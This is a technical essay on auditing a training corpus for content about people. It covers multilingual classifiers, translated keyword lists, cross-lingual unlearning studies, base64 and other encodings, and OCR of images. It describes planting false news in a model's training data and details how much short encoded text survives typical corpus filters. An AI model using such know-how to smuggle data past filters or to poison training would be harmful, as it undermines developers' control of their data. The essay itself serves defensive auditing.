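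The GPT-4 scores in the table are from 2023 and no longer show what such models can do. They also partly reflect the prompting, since GPT-4 scored only 76.6 per cent in English. Its 10.1 per cent on the Nilotic languages is below the 14 per cent that random guessing among seven topics would give, probably because many of its answers weren't usable. GPT-4 averaged about 53 per cent when each family is weighted by its number of languages. In 2025, Beyene and colleagues gave the same test sentences to newer models, and GPT-4o averaged 80.6 per cent.

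| Region | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 85.1 | 87.5 | 88.2 |
| East Asia | 85.0 | 87.2 | 86.7 |
| South Asia | 81.5 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| South-East Asia | 75.8 | 80.9 | 84.5 |
| Americas and Oceania | 69.5 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| Africa | 59.9 | 69.6 | 74.9 |

The row for the Americas and Oceania probably overstates performance, because the topic test covers only about five languages there, two of them creoles. Beyene and colleagues also tested whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, using more indigenous languages of the Americas. On this test, where guessing would score 33 per cent, GPT-4o scored 49.1 per cent for that region and 84.8 per cent for western, northern and southern Europe.

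Newer models probably do better, but an auditor needs figures for a particular model and language. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes a public leaderboard that updates automatically and covers up to 200 languages. The leaderboard doesn't test for recognition of human-related content either, but a model that fails at translation and simple questions in a language is unlikely to audit text in that language well.

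In the *mSTEB* topic test, the best large language models did about as well overall as an encoder-based classifier trained only on English. For languages the encoder covers, it therefore makes more sense to start with a classifier that needs little compute and use a large model only for uncertain cases than to run the large model on everything. This works only if the classifier's confidence scores reliably show which cases are uncertain.

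A confidence threshold can fail when probabilities are spread over many categories, as happened in *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026). The study examined which cultural topics appear in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two web corpora with 30.9 billion documents between them. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents for each of 5,954 combinations of language and region, covering 297 languages, and grouped the documents into 801,344 topics by their embeddings. Their software then matched each topic to one of 14 cultural categories and passed it to a language model if the best match had a probability below 0.5. Because the probabilities were spread over all 14 categories, the best match averaged only 0.12, and 99.97 per cent of the topics went to the language model.

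The language model changed 7.1 per cent of the labels it checked. This figure can't be treated as the software's error rate, because the model saw the software's top three categories before choosing, which may have made it more likely to agree. Grouping documents into topics saved a lot of work, since the model judged topics rather than tens of millions of documents. But grouping is better for finding a corpus's main subjects than for finding rare content, because three family letters among 10,000 chemistry papers wouldn't form their own topic.

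### Why translated keyword lists fail

A keyword list runs faster than any model, and software can translate an English one in seconds, but the translated list usually works much worse than the original. This is because it contains dictionary forms, and in many languages most words in running text take other forms. A search for the Finnish "äiti" (mother) finds "äitini" (my mother), but not "äidin" (mother's) or "äidille" (to the mother), because the t changes to a d.

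German joins words into compounds, so a whole-word search for "Mutter" (mother) misses "Schwiegermutter" (mother-in-law). Searching inside words finds it, but also matches "Mutterlauge", the liquid that remains after a substance crystallises. "Mutter" can also mean the nut on a bolt, so both searches will flag a good deal of engineering text.

Chinese is written without spaces between words. Software that splits text at spaces treats a whole clause as one word, so a whole-word search for 母亲 (mother) finds almost nothing. If the auditor searches for the single character 母 instead, the search also matches 分母 (denominator) and 酵母 (yeast). In a corpus of mathematics and biology, these words may be far more common than references to mothers.

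Some sentences about people contain no word that could go on a keyword list. Spanish speakers usually leave out the subject pronoun, so "Llora mucho y duerme mal" can mean "She cries a lot and sleeps badly" without any word for "she". An English list that relied on "he", "she" and "they" would lose most of its usefulness when translated.

The spelling of names also varies between languages. The Russian mathematician Чебышёв is Chebyshev in English, Tchebychev in French and Tschebyscheff in older German papers, and Russian printers often leave the dots off the ё. A list of names must include every spelling in each script, and the auditor has to decide whether a mention of Chebyshev polynomials is about Chebyshev.

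Software that reduces words to their dictionary forms solves some of these problems in the languages it covers, and word-splitting software helps with Chinese. A list written from scratch by a native speaker is also better than a translated one. Lists remain a good choice for fixed strings, such as particular names or job titles in form headers, and as a last resort in languages that no available model handles. But a list shouldn't decide which documents reach a classifier, as it did in the filter by O'Brien and colleagues.

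### Romanised, mixed and non-standard text

Tools for a language may not work on all text labelled as that language. People often type Russian, Arabic or Hindi in Latin letters. "Моя мама — медсестра" (my mum is a nurse) becomes "Moya mama medsestra", or "Moja mama medsestra" under another convention, and a language identifier could easily mistake the second version for Polish. Arabic speakers also use digits for sounds that English lacks, as in "7abibi" (my darling), so a cleaning step that strips out digits damages the word.

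The closest evidence comes from *SIB-200*, which includes eight languages written in two scripts each. XLM-R did better with one of the two scripts, usually the more common one, while n-gram classifiers were less affected. Those sentences had standard spelling, unlike chat messages. An auditor can convert romanised text back to its usual script and classify the result, add romanised examples to the training data, or pass the lines to a large language model.

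In code-switching, a writer mixes languages within a text or even a sentence. "Meri maa nurse hain, she works nights" starts in Hindi and ends in English. If the software cuts the sentence at the switch, the second half no longer identifies who works nights. It is better to classify the whole passage and search it with both languages' keyword lists. Little can be said about accuracy on mixed text. *IndicParam* (2025), a set of exam questions in Indian languages, notes that earlier tests rarely include such text, and itself adds only mixed English and Sanskrit.

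Dialects cause similar trouble within a single language, including English. African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak, has its own grammar. For example, "He at home" leaves out "is", and "He be driving" means that he drives regularly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for this variety in 12 open training corpora, and their detector found it in 0.0009 to 0.18 per cent of documents.

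Three native speakers checked 1,054 texts from C4 and found that the detector was often wrong. They found features of the dialect in 44.7 per cent of texts to which the detector gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those it scored over 0.9. Many of the errors were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which contain words typical of the dialect but no sentences. Auditors therefore need to check high-confidence labels as well as low-confidence ones.

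C4's builders deleted every page that contained a word from a list of banned terms. Deas and colleagues compared the corpus with a version that kept those pages. They found that the word list removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those a detector had labelled as African American Language, though the detector's errors may explain some of the difference. They also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language.

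A word list can perform very differently on two varieties of the same language, so high recall on edited English doesn't show that an audit works on dialect. Auditors should test their English tools on dialect, informal posts and learners' English before they consider the English stratum finished.

### Does it matter if users only write in English?

If the audit clears the English text but misses some Finnish text about people, the missed text may still affect what the developer's users see, even if they write only in English. The best evidence for this comes from research on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove something a model has learned.

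Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, planted false news in a model's training data. They added a false detail to each of 100 real news stories and had GPT-4o write 100 true articles and 20 false ones per story. They translated the false articles into eight languages, four with plenty of online text (German, French, Chinese and Russian) and four with much less (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian). They fine-tuned a separate copy of the open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for each of these languages and for English, using the true articles in English and the false ones in that language.

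Finally, they asked each model 100 questions about the false details. When the questions were in the language of the false articles, at least 60 answers repeated the false information. When the questions were in English, at least 20 did, whatever language the articles were in. A model trained only on the true articles gave almost no false answers, so the questions alone weren't causing them. The paper's figures for Hausa conflict, because it also reports at most 11 false answers when the questions were in any language but Hausa.

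Lu and Koehn then tried to remove the false information by training the model to make the false articles less likely and the true ones more likely. They varied the language of the false articles used in this training. The table shows how the number of false answers changed when the original false news was not in English.

| Language of unlearning | Asked in English | Asked in the original language | Asked in other widely used languages | Asked in less-used languages |
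|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller falls, some rises |
| The original language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages | +30% | Not given | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half the original | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

English-only unlearning worked for English questions. For a developer who cares only about those, the important finding is that the false news reached English in the first place. The 90 per cent figure would still mislead anyone who tested in English and concluded that the information was gone.

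Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, found that even tests in English can mislead. They invented 40 people with seven attributes each, including a birthday, a religion and a hobby, and fine-tuned two models on questions and answers about them in five languages until the models had memorised nearly all of them. They then applied unlearning in English only. Qwen2, a multilingual model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored zero on exact matches in English, German, Korean and Russian, so the unlearning appeared to have succeeded completely.

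Qwen2 was answering in Chinese. The researchers measured how much of each answer was in a different language from the question, and found 100 per cent for English, German and Russian questions and 96 per cent for Korean ones. Some of these Chinese answers still contained the information the model was supposed to have lost, but the scoring compared them with English, German, Korean or Russian text and counted every one as forgotten. Llama 2, which learned mostly from English, showed almost no such switching. Tests of a model's knowledge about people should therefore judge the meaning of its answers, whatever their language.

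#### How far facts travel

In both studies, English text helped the facts transfer between languages. Lu and Koehn's models had been trained on true English articles about the same events and may have linked the false details to them, and Hwang's team trained on all five languages at once. *μ²-Bench*, a later benchmark by Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), is closer to the auditor's problem. They invented 250 people with 20 attributes each and wrote 5,000 questions and answers about them in 12 languages. They trained two models on facts about 200 of these people in four languages, then asked about the same people in four others. In one version, the training languages were Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, and the test languages were English, Latvian, Korean and Urdu.

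In that version, before any unlearning, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 79 to 80 per cent of the questions correctly in the languages it hadn't been trained on. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion answered only 24 to 27 per cent correctly in those languages, although it got almost every answer right in the training languages. When the team trained the models on English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans instead, Qwen2.5 reached 41 to 43 per cent in the test languages and Gemma 3 reached 77 to 80 per cent.

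So facts can transfer between languages very well or rather badly, depending on the model. Some of Qwen2.5's correct answers may have been guesses, because the researchers drew the attributes from fixed lists. The scores are averages over four languages and don't show how either model did in English alone. Lu and Koehn's results were also mixed. Questions in the original language always led to far more false answers than was typical in other languages. When asked questions in less-used languages, the model often answered in the language of the false articles, as if the knowledge had stayed tied to the language in which the model learned it.

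Unlearning in *μ²-Bench* was just as uneven. In the version with Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, the researchers used four methods to try to remove information about ten people from the models. Afterwards, Gemma 3 still answered 76 to 79 per cent of the questions about them correctly in the test languages, and at least 97 per cent in the training languages. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell to between 16 and 21 per cent in the test languages. The researchers had tuned every method to preserve information about the other people, which limited how much each could remove.

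This is only indirect evidence about filtering before training. The researchers added a small set of facts, in many rewordings or with heavy repetition, to models that had already learned dozens of languages from huge corpora. A domain-restricted model trained mostly on English may have much weaker links between its languages. Its English text would also mention few people to whom the model could link facts learned in other languages. But Blevins and Zettlemoyer's results suggest that models can learn something of a language from a very small share of their training data.

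To settle the matter, researchers would have to train two models from scratch on the same science corpus, removing the foreign-language text about people for only one of them, and question both in English. None of these studies did that. Until someone does, it is risky to assume that a Finnish passage is harmless because the users write in English. The invented corpus has only 4 billion tokens of foreign prose, and running a multilingual classifier over them would take very little compute compared with training the model.

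## Finding and decoding encoded text

A multilingual classifier finds nothing in a Finnish sentence stored as base64 until an auditor locates the string and decodes it. Decoding is easier than translation in that a known rule recovers the original exactly. Noticing these strings is the hard part, because they look much like the keys, hashes and image data around them.

### How base64 works

Some formats, such as email, can safely carry only plain characters. Programs therefore use base64 to turn any file into a string of letters, digits and the signs + and /. Computers store text as eight-bit numbers called bytes. A base64 encoder takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes one character for each group. Base64 gets its name from the 64 values that six bits can take.

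In Base64, the sentence "She felt ashamed." becomes the 24 characters `U2hlIGZlbHQgYXNoYW1lZC4=`. The bytes for S, h and e are 01010011, 01101000 and 01100101. Split into groups of six bits, they become 010100, 110110, 100001 and 100101, or 20, 54, 33 and 37, which stand for U, 2, h and l in the standard table. The sentence has 17 bytes, so two are left over after five groups of three, and the encoder pads the last group with an equals sign.

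### Other encodings and where they come from

Base64 is only one of several encodings in ordinary data. The table shows 人, the Chinese and Japanese character for "person", in seven forms.

| Form | 人 | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | `5Lq6` | Email attachments, images in notebooks and web pages |
| Hexadecimal | `e4baba` | Database dumps, network logs |
| Percent-encoding | `%E4%BA%BA` | Web addresses |
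| Quoted-printable | `=E4=BA=BA` | Email |
| Unicode escape | `\u4eba` | JSON files, source code, notebooks |
| HTML entity | `&#20154;` | Web pages |
| Wrong character set | `äºº` | Old files, badly converted databases |

Unicode escapes are probably the easiest to overlook. JSON is a common text format for structured data, including Jupyter notebooks, and Python's standard JSON library escapes every non-ASCII character by default. The Russian "Мама" (Mum) becomes `\u041c\u0430\u043c\u0430`. A script count on the raw file finds Latin letters and digits but no Cyrillic, so a file full of Russian can end up in the English stratum.

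Encoding sometimes hides the words an auditor is looking for, such as names. Email headers traditionally allow only unaccented Latin letters, so mail programs encode a sender's name if it contains anything else. The Finnish name Päivi can arrive as `=?utf-8?B?UMOkaXZp?=`, while Anna stays readable. If an audit skips encoded headers, the names it misses will mostly belong to people whose languages use accented or non-Latin letters.

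Mail programs send ZIP attachments as base64. Decoding the base64 yields only the compressed bytes, which still look like random data, so the auditor also has to unpack the archive to read its contents.

Text decoded with the wrong character set, such as "Ìàìà" for "Мама", has no marker showing that it is garbled. To repair it, the auditor uses the wrong character set to convert the characters back into bytes, then decodes those bytes with the right one. If the character sets are unknown, the auditor can easily try a few likely pairs and keep any result that a language identifier recognises. The repair fails if an earlier program replaced the bytes it couldn't interpret with question marks, because the original bytes are lost.

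### One word, three search strings

Searching for keywords in their encoded form, without decoding the text, works badly for base64. The encoder processes bytes in groups of three, so the characters that represent a word depend on its position in the text.

If the number of bytes before "human" is a multiple of three, the Base64 text contains `aHVtYW`. With one more byte in front, it contains `h1bWFu`, and with two more, `odW1hb`. These strings leave out the characters at the edges, which mix bits from "human" with bits from its neighbours.

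Searching for "Human" as well as "human" requires adding `SHVtYW` and `IdW1hb` for two of the positions, but `h1bWFu` covers both spellings in the third. Many keyword tools also convert text to lower case before searching, which corrupts base64 because `h` and `H` stand for different values. Mail programs usually break base64 into lines of 76 characters, and a search string split across two lines won't match.

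Short words are worse because they match by accident. In two of the three positions, "she" fixes only three characters, and a given three-character string appears about once every 262,000 (64³) characters of random base64. A corpus with many embedded images would produce a large number of false matches.

Searching for encoded keywords is still useful for a quick look at a corpus or for finding one long, unusual name. For anything more, decoding the strings is better because ordinary tools then work on every word in them.

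### From suspicious string to readable text

The search starts with patterns. Several encodings have distinctive markers, such as `%` followed by two hexadecimal digits or `\u` followed by four. Base64 is harder to recognize because its only marker is the equals signs that sometimes end it. Any run of letters whose length is a multiple of four is valid base64, including the word "chemical". A minimum length of about 20 characters excludes most ordinary words and still catches strings such as `U2hlIGZlbHQgYXNoYW1lZC4=`. The pattern should also allow for line breaks and for a variant used in web addresses that replaces `+` and `/` with `-` and `_`.

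Character statistics help to rank the longer candidates. One common measure is entropy, which is higher when a string uses many different characters about equally often:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the string made up of character c. Random base64 approaches 6 bits per character, while English letters score a little over 4. Random hexadecimal reaches only 4, so entropy won't separate it from English, but its alphabet of 16 characters will. Entropy is also a poor guide to short strings. Even if all 24 characters of a string were different, it would score only 4.6.

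A simpler measure is the number of characters per token. Language models split text with a tokeniser, which has single tokens for common words but builds unfamiliar strings from short pieces. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives an example of a 613-character English passage that takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. With every letter shifted three places along the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

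An auditor can detect base64 by measuring the average number of characters per token. In a test on about 20,000 English prompts and copies of them in five encoded forms, including base64, thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser, separated base64 from plain English with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy. The method worked on strings as short as about three tokens, so an auditor can slide a small window along a document to find an encoded string inside ordinary prose.

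The method did much worse at distinguishing encoded text from Chinese and Arabic, which also average few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan work around this with a second, older tokeniser. An auditor who has already counted scripts can instead run the test only on Latin-script text, since base64 always uses Latin letters. Scientific text is likely to cause more false alarms than prompts did, because chemical formulas, gene sequences and part numbers also break into short tokens. Wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the English prose in the invented corpus would produce 800 million tokens of false alarms.

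False alarms matter less here than in most of the audit because the auditor can remove them with little computation, by decoding every candidate and checking whether the result is text. For example, the word "Chemical" decodes as Base64 to six bytes that aren't readable text. Six random bytes would all be printable English characters about once in 380 tries, but 17 random bytes only about once in 20 million. If a long string decodes to readable text, it is almost certainly encoded text.

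The check should accept any bytes that form valid text in UTF-8 (the usual way of storing Unicode) or another plausible character set, then use a language identifier to test whether the result resembles a language. If the check required English characters, it would reject "Äitini on sairaanhoitaja". Bytes that aren't text may still be a known type of file. The file-type detector can recognise archives, which the auditor unpacks, and images, which go to the image stratum.

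Decoded text can contain more encoded text. Web pages often include strings that two programs have escaped in turn, such as `&amp;Auml;itini`, which decodes to `&Auml;itini` and then to "Äitini". To read an email attachment, an auditor might have to decode base64 into a ZIP file, extract a JSON file from it, and convert the JSON file's Unicode escapes into Russian. The auditor repeats the procedure until nothing more decodes, but limits the depth and the total size because a small archive can unpack into an enormous file.

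Decoded text goes back to the start of the ordinary audit, with a script count, language identification and a classifier suited to the language. Each decoded passage needs a record of where it came from, because the model will receive the encoded version and the auditor must be able to find that version again and remove it.

Some strings cannot be decoded, such as encryption keys, which are random, and hashes, which cannot be reversed. An auditor who suspects that a log contains hashed email addresses can still hash a list of known addresses and look for matches. Strings that remain unexplained belong in the unassigned stratum, with a note of what the auditor tried.

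### What a typical filter leaves behind

Many corpus builders already filter out encoded text, but for a different purpose. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe the training data for StarCoder 2, a family of open models for writing code. One of their filters looks for three patterns:

- at least 64 base64 characters in a row
- at least eight hexadecimal bytes in a row
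- at least eight Unicode escapes in a row

The paper's filters delete a file if any match is longer than 1,024 characters or if matches make up more than half of the file. The builders of Common Corpus, a large open training corpus, reused them in 2025.

The longest base64 run that survives is 1,024 characters. It holds 768 bytes, or roughly 120 English words, enough for a short letter or a doctor's note. A file can contain any number of runs as long as they fill no more than half of it. A file of 100,000 characters could contain 48 runs of the maximum length, separated by ordinary code, with nearly 5,800 English words encoded in them.

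Strings shorter than 64 characters don't count towards either limit. Base64 encodes 45 bytes of text in 60 characters, so encoded sentences such as "She felt ashamed." and "My mother is a nurse" go undetected, however often they occur.

The rule for Unicode escapes treats Russian and Chinese differently. Python leaves spaces unescaped because they are basic English characters, so every space in a Russian sentence ends the run of escapes, and words of seven letters or fewer never match. The filter would delete a Russian file only if longer words filled more than half of it, so an informal family letter of 2,000 characters would probably survive. Chinese has no spaces and its punctuation is escaped too, so an unbroken run passes the limit after 170 characters, and the filter would delete a letter of 200.

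Other rules in the pipeline catch some of what this one misses. Lozhkov and colleagues also removed most code files with a line longer than 1,000 characters. They allowed up to 100,000 characters per line in formats such as HTML, JSON and plain text, where stray prose is more likely.

The team built the filter to remove low-quality training data, so none of this is a fault. Encoded strings in code are mostly images and other binary data, which a model gains little from trying to predict, so there is no need to decode them for that purpose. *Zyda* (2024) describes a similar approach to building an open corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. Its builders removed whole documents full of random numbers, "cryptographic strings" or unrelated web addresses, and accepted that about 20 per cent of the deleted documents looked unobjectionable.

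A corpus that has been through such a filter may mislead an auditor, though. A photograph rarely fits into 768 bytes, but a name, an address or a short message easily does, so the filter removes most of the images and leaves many of the short strings that could be text. The number of deleted files also can't be used to estimate how much human-related content there was, because nobody looked inside them.

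### Can a model read base64?

The surviving strings matter more if a model can decode them, and large models can decode base64 in a prompt. *Base64Bench* (2025) asked models to encode and decode 1,700 strings without tools or written-out reasoning. As of October 2025, the best was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got 75.9 per cent exactly right across encoding and decoding combined. Most models were better at decoding than encoding. Everyday words and error messages were much easier than random characters, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still decoded 58 per cent of random strings of about 130 characters without a mistake. Current models are probably better, and the results excluded some models that were newer at the time because they refused the task or set off safety filters.

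*LLMs Understand Base64* (Florian Hartmann, 2024) explains the ability as a form of compression. A model that had to memorise every string in both plain and encoded form would need far more capacity than one that learned the rule. This fits the benchmark, where large models handled random strings they could not have seen, while the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, handled little beyond some common words. A domain-restricted model of that size may never learn the rule, particularly if its corpus contains few examples of plain text next to the encoded version.

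Decoding a prompt is different from learning facts from encoded training data. During training, a model is trained to predict the next token of `U2hlIGZlbHQg…`, which doesn't require it to work out what the encoded sentence means.

### What ciphered training data teaches

The largest relevant experiment used a cipher instead of base64. In *Crypto-LLM*, Kobashi, Uchiyama and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models on private text without letting them memorise it. They report enciphering about 7.5 billion of roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web text and training a 551-million-parameter model on the enciphered text. They then trained it further on the remaining 2.5 billion tokens in plain English.

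Their cipher was polyalphabetic, meaning it shifts each letter along the alphabet by an amount that changes from letter to letter, following a repeating key. With shifts of 1, 2 and 3, "mother" becomes "nqwigu". If the word starts one place later in the key, it becomes "orujhs", and one place later again, "ppvkft". The number of possible encoded forms of a word grows with the key's length, from one for a key of length 1 to as many as 100 for a key of length 100.

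For comparison, the team trained one model on plain text throughout and another on the plain quarter alone. They tested all the models on seven standard benchmarks, mostly of common sense and school science. They also had each model fill in the missing name in 1,000 sentences, choosing from 1,000 names, and counted how many long passages of training text each model reproduced.

| Training | Benchmark average | Names right out of 1,000 | Passages of 35 or more words reproduced |
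|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text throughout | 42.8% | 68 | 35 |
| Cipher with key length 1, then plain | 37.5% | 16 | 6 |
| Cipher with key length 10, then plain | 37.5% | 11 | 1 |
| Cipher with key length 100, then plain | 34.8% | 7 | 2 |
| Plain quarter only | 34.8% | 4 | 0 |

Text ciphered with the two shorter keys gave about a third of the benefit of the same text in plain English. With the longest key, the average score didn't improve. The models are small, and random guessing would average 35.7 per cent, so some of the differences may be noise. The clearest gain was on easy science questions, where the score rose from 36.5 to 45.7 per cent with the shortest key, compared with 53.1 per cent when all the text was plain.

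Models do carry something useful over from ciphered text to English, but it may be general patterns of language rather than facts. The best clue in the table is the score on names, which was 16 with the simplest cipher and 4 without the ciphered text. The higher score could mean that the model learned a few names from the ciphered text, or that a better grasp of English helped it judge which name suits a sentence. Kobashi and colleagues describe the mechanism of transfer as unclear.

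Base64 should be easier to learn from than this cipher because it follows the same rule in every file on the internet, and a web corpus includes tutorials that show encoded and plain text side by side. The cipher's key was random and appeared nowhere else. A word also has only three forms in base64, however long the text. But base64 hides the spaces and blends neighbouring letters together, whereas the cipher left spaces, digits and punctuation in place, so the model could still detect where words began and ended. It isn't obvious whether this outweighs base64's advantages.

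### Would encoded facts come out in plain language?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Pretraining on Encrypted Synthetic Data for Privacy-Preserving LLMs*, came closer to testing facts about people. They encrypted the names and places in a set of Chinese court cases, wrote the result in base64, and left the rest of the text readable. A given name always got the same code. Further training on text generated from these cases raised the Chinese model Qwen2.5's score from 39 to 61 per cent on 72 multiple-choice questions that used the codes. The training did not improve its score when the questions used the real names.

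The model had learned what happened to each coded person but could not connect the code to a name, as one would expect with strong encryption, which nobody can undo without the key. The result doesn't carry over to plain base64, which has no key, so a model that knows the rule could in principle recover the names. It also suggests that coding names is not enough to make a text safe for a domain-restricted model, since this model still learned about people from the court cases.

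Other research gives some reason to think that facts stay tied to the form in which a model learns them. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained models on two copies of English that differed only in the number assigned to each token. This alone kept what a model learned in one copy largely separate from the other. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) found a similar effect for grammar, where the benefit of earlier training nearly vanished if the two languages shared no vocabulary, even when both were English. Base64 differs somewhat because its tokens also occur in ordinary text, with unrelated meanings.

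Repetition may not help either. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) trained models on invented biographies until the models had memorised them almost perfectly, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about the people. Accuracy on people who weren't in the fine-tuning questions stayed close to zero unless the training data had described each person in several wordings. An encoded passage in a real corpus usually has one wording, copied from file to file. But the encoded copy hardly matters if the same fact also appears elsewhere in plain text.

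No published study seems to have planted facts in ordinary base64 during pretraining and then asked about them in plain language. The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could invent a few hundred people and train one model with their biographies in base64, one with them in plain text and one without them, then ask all three the same English questions. A fourth model should get the base64 biographies plus many unrelated sentences in both plain and encoded form, since learning the encoding rule may be what enables a model to recall the facts in English. A null result at 500 million parameters would be weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

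My guess is that short, scattered strings teach a small model almost nothing about people, but an auditor doesn't need to rely on that guess, because decoding them takes little compute. Suppose the 1 billion encoded tokens in the invented corpus were all base64, at two characters per token, and a tenth of them held English text. Decoding would add only about 23 million words to the 80 billion tokens of English prose that the auditor already has to check.

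## Reading text in images and scanned pages

Base64 strings often decode to pictures, which word lists and text classifiers can't read. The invented corpus also contains 5 billion tokens of scanned journals, diagrams and photographs. As with other data, what the auditor has to check depends on what the model will receive.

For a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, the relevant data is the pictures, any words in them, and the captions. For a text model trained on OCR output, it is only the words the OCR software produced, so a photograph without words matters only if the software described it.

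If the developer drops the images, their captions, file names and any labels copied from charts stay in the corpus unless someone removes them too. The auditor should also confirm that the images are gone, since notebooks and web pages often store them as base64 inside the text.

### What one audit found in web images

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes CommonPool, a dataset for training models on images. It consists of 12.8 billion images from Common Crawl, each with the alt text that a web page used to describe it. The researchers released links rather than the images themselves, along with software that downloads the images and by default blurs any face that a detector had found.

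Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a random 12.8 million samples, or 0.1 per cent of CommonPool. When they downloaded the samples in April 2025, 21 per cent of the images were no longer available, but the captions were. They extracted text from the images with PaddleOCR, which had worked best of several open-source tools they tested on images from the dataset. They then ran Microsoft Presidio, a program for finding personal data, on both the captions and the extracted text.

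| Type of data | Captions flagged | Image text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Addresses | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
| Dates and times | 500,000 | 880,000 |
| Demographic terms | 86,000 | 240,000 |
| Email addresses | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Government ID numbers | 4,100 | 2,800 |
| Financial account numbers | 1,800 | 1,200 |

An audit of the captions alone would have missed at least 2 million of the samples that Presidio flagged for names. But many of the flags were false. Presidio sometimes mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, and garbled OCR output probably caused some false alarms too. The table is therefore better evidence that auditors need to read text in images than of how many names that text contains.

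Captions had more flags for email addresses and ID numbers. One possible reason is that these have to match a strict pattern, so a single misread character can hide them.

Because of the false flags, Hong and colleagues checked candidates by eye before counting them as findings. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, US Social Security numbers, passports and birth certificates. They do not estimate how many such documents the whole dataset contains.

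Researchers searched the image text in CommonPool for terms such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae". The search returned 3,770 samples, and 3,634 of the images could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that wasn't obviously fake. The researchers matched 168 of them to a real person by finding an online profile or news story that shared at least three details, such as a job title and a graduation year. From this they estimate that CommonPool contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumé images of people with a public online presence. Some résumés also included details about other people, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children.

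For a domain-restricted model, the 805 images matter more than the 168, because a résumé describes a person whether or not that person is on LinkedIn. Multiplying the 805 by a thousand gives about 805,000 such images in the full dataset.

#### Names and locations in metadata

Cameras and editing programs add information to image files in fields called Exif tags. CommonPool's download software extracts these tags and saves them with each image. Hong and colleagues found full names in the tags for the artist and the camera's owner, though some of these tags named companies. About 102,000 images had a location tag. The team examined 5,000 of these and found that 28.6 per cent gave an exact latitude and longitude. About 6 per cent of those also came with a full name.

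A model trained only on pixels doesn't receive Exif tags, but a developer could easily include them by converting each image and its metadata into one text record. PDF files have similar fields, which often contain the name of whoever made the document. Deleting all such fields is simplest, since details like a camera owner's name will rarely be useful for training a science model.

#### Faces that the blurring missed

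To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random samples. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none. The team looked at all of these and counted 854 with real human faces, 357 with drawings and 234 false alarms. At that rate, between 100 and 119 million images in the full dataset contain human faces, none of them blurred. Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 pixels, or about 20 by 20.

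The true number is probably higher, because the test can't count faces that both detectors missed. An auditor looking for human-related content should also count the drawings, since a model can learn what people look like from an engraving or a cartoon.

Blurring more faces would still leave people in the images. Hong and colleagues note that models trained on the blurred version of CommonPool could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance. CommonPool's curators suggest that the models learned from other parts of the image or from faces the detector had missed. For a domain-restricted model, removing the whole image is safer.

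#### How far the results carry over

Hong and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, because their tools miss some personal data and they analysed only English text. They would probably have missed an image of a letter written in Finnish. An auditor can send such text to the multilingual tools described earlier.

The audit was also limited to privacy, which is narrower than human-related content. A screenshot of an anonymous family argument contains no personal data in this sense, but a model could learn a lot about people from it. The rates come from ordinary web pages, so they are a poor guide to how many people appear in a collection of physics journals.

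### How OCR goes wrong

Older OCR programs recognise characters mostly by their shape. They have trouble with handwriting, which varies from person to person, and with low-resolution scans, where "m" and "rn" look alike. A program set up for English may also force other scripts into Latin letters, turning the Russian "сестра" (sister) into the meaningless "cectpa".

Page layout causes different errors. If the software reads straight across two columns, it mixes sentences from both, such as one about crystals and one about the author's wife. A keyword search can still find "wife", but a classifier may misclassify the passage. Text inside figures is often small or rotated, and the software may skip it or return only scattered letters.

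A single misread letter can cause a keyword filter to miss a document. Suppose an audit sends a document to a classifier only if it contains two listed words, as the biology filter by O'Brien and colleagues does, and the list includes "wife" and "mother". A scanned physics paper ends with the sentence "My wife and my mother typed the manuscript", but the OCR software transcribes "mother" as "rnother". The extracted text then contains only one listed word, so the document is not sent to the classifier.

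How often this happens depends on the error rate. If the software misreads each letter with probability e, and errors are independent, it reads a word of n letters correctly with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. "Mother" has six letters, and the two words together have ten.

| Letters misread | "Mother" survives | Both words survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 90% |
| 2% | 89% | 82% |
| 5% | 74% | 60% |
| 10% | 53% | 35% |

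Real OCR errors cluster on smudged or faded pages, so a bad scan may lose most of its words even when the average error rate is low. Recall is therefore worth checking separately on the worst scans.

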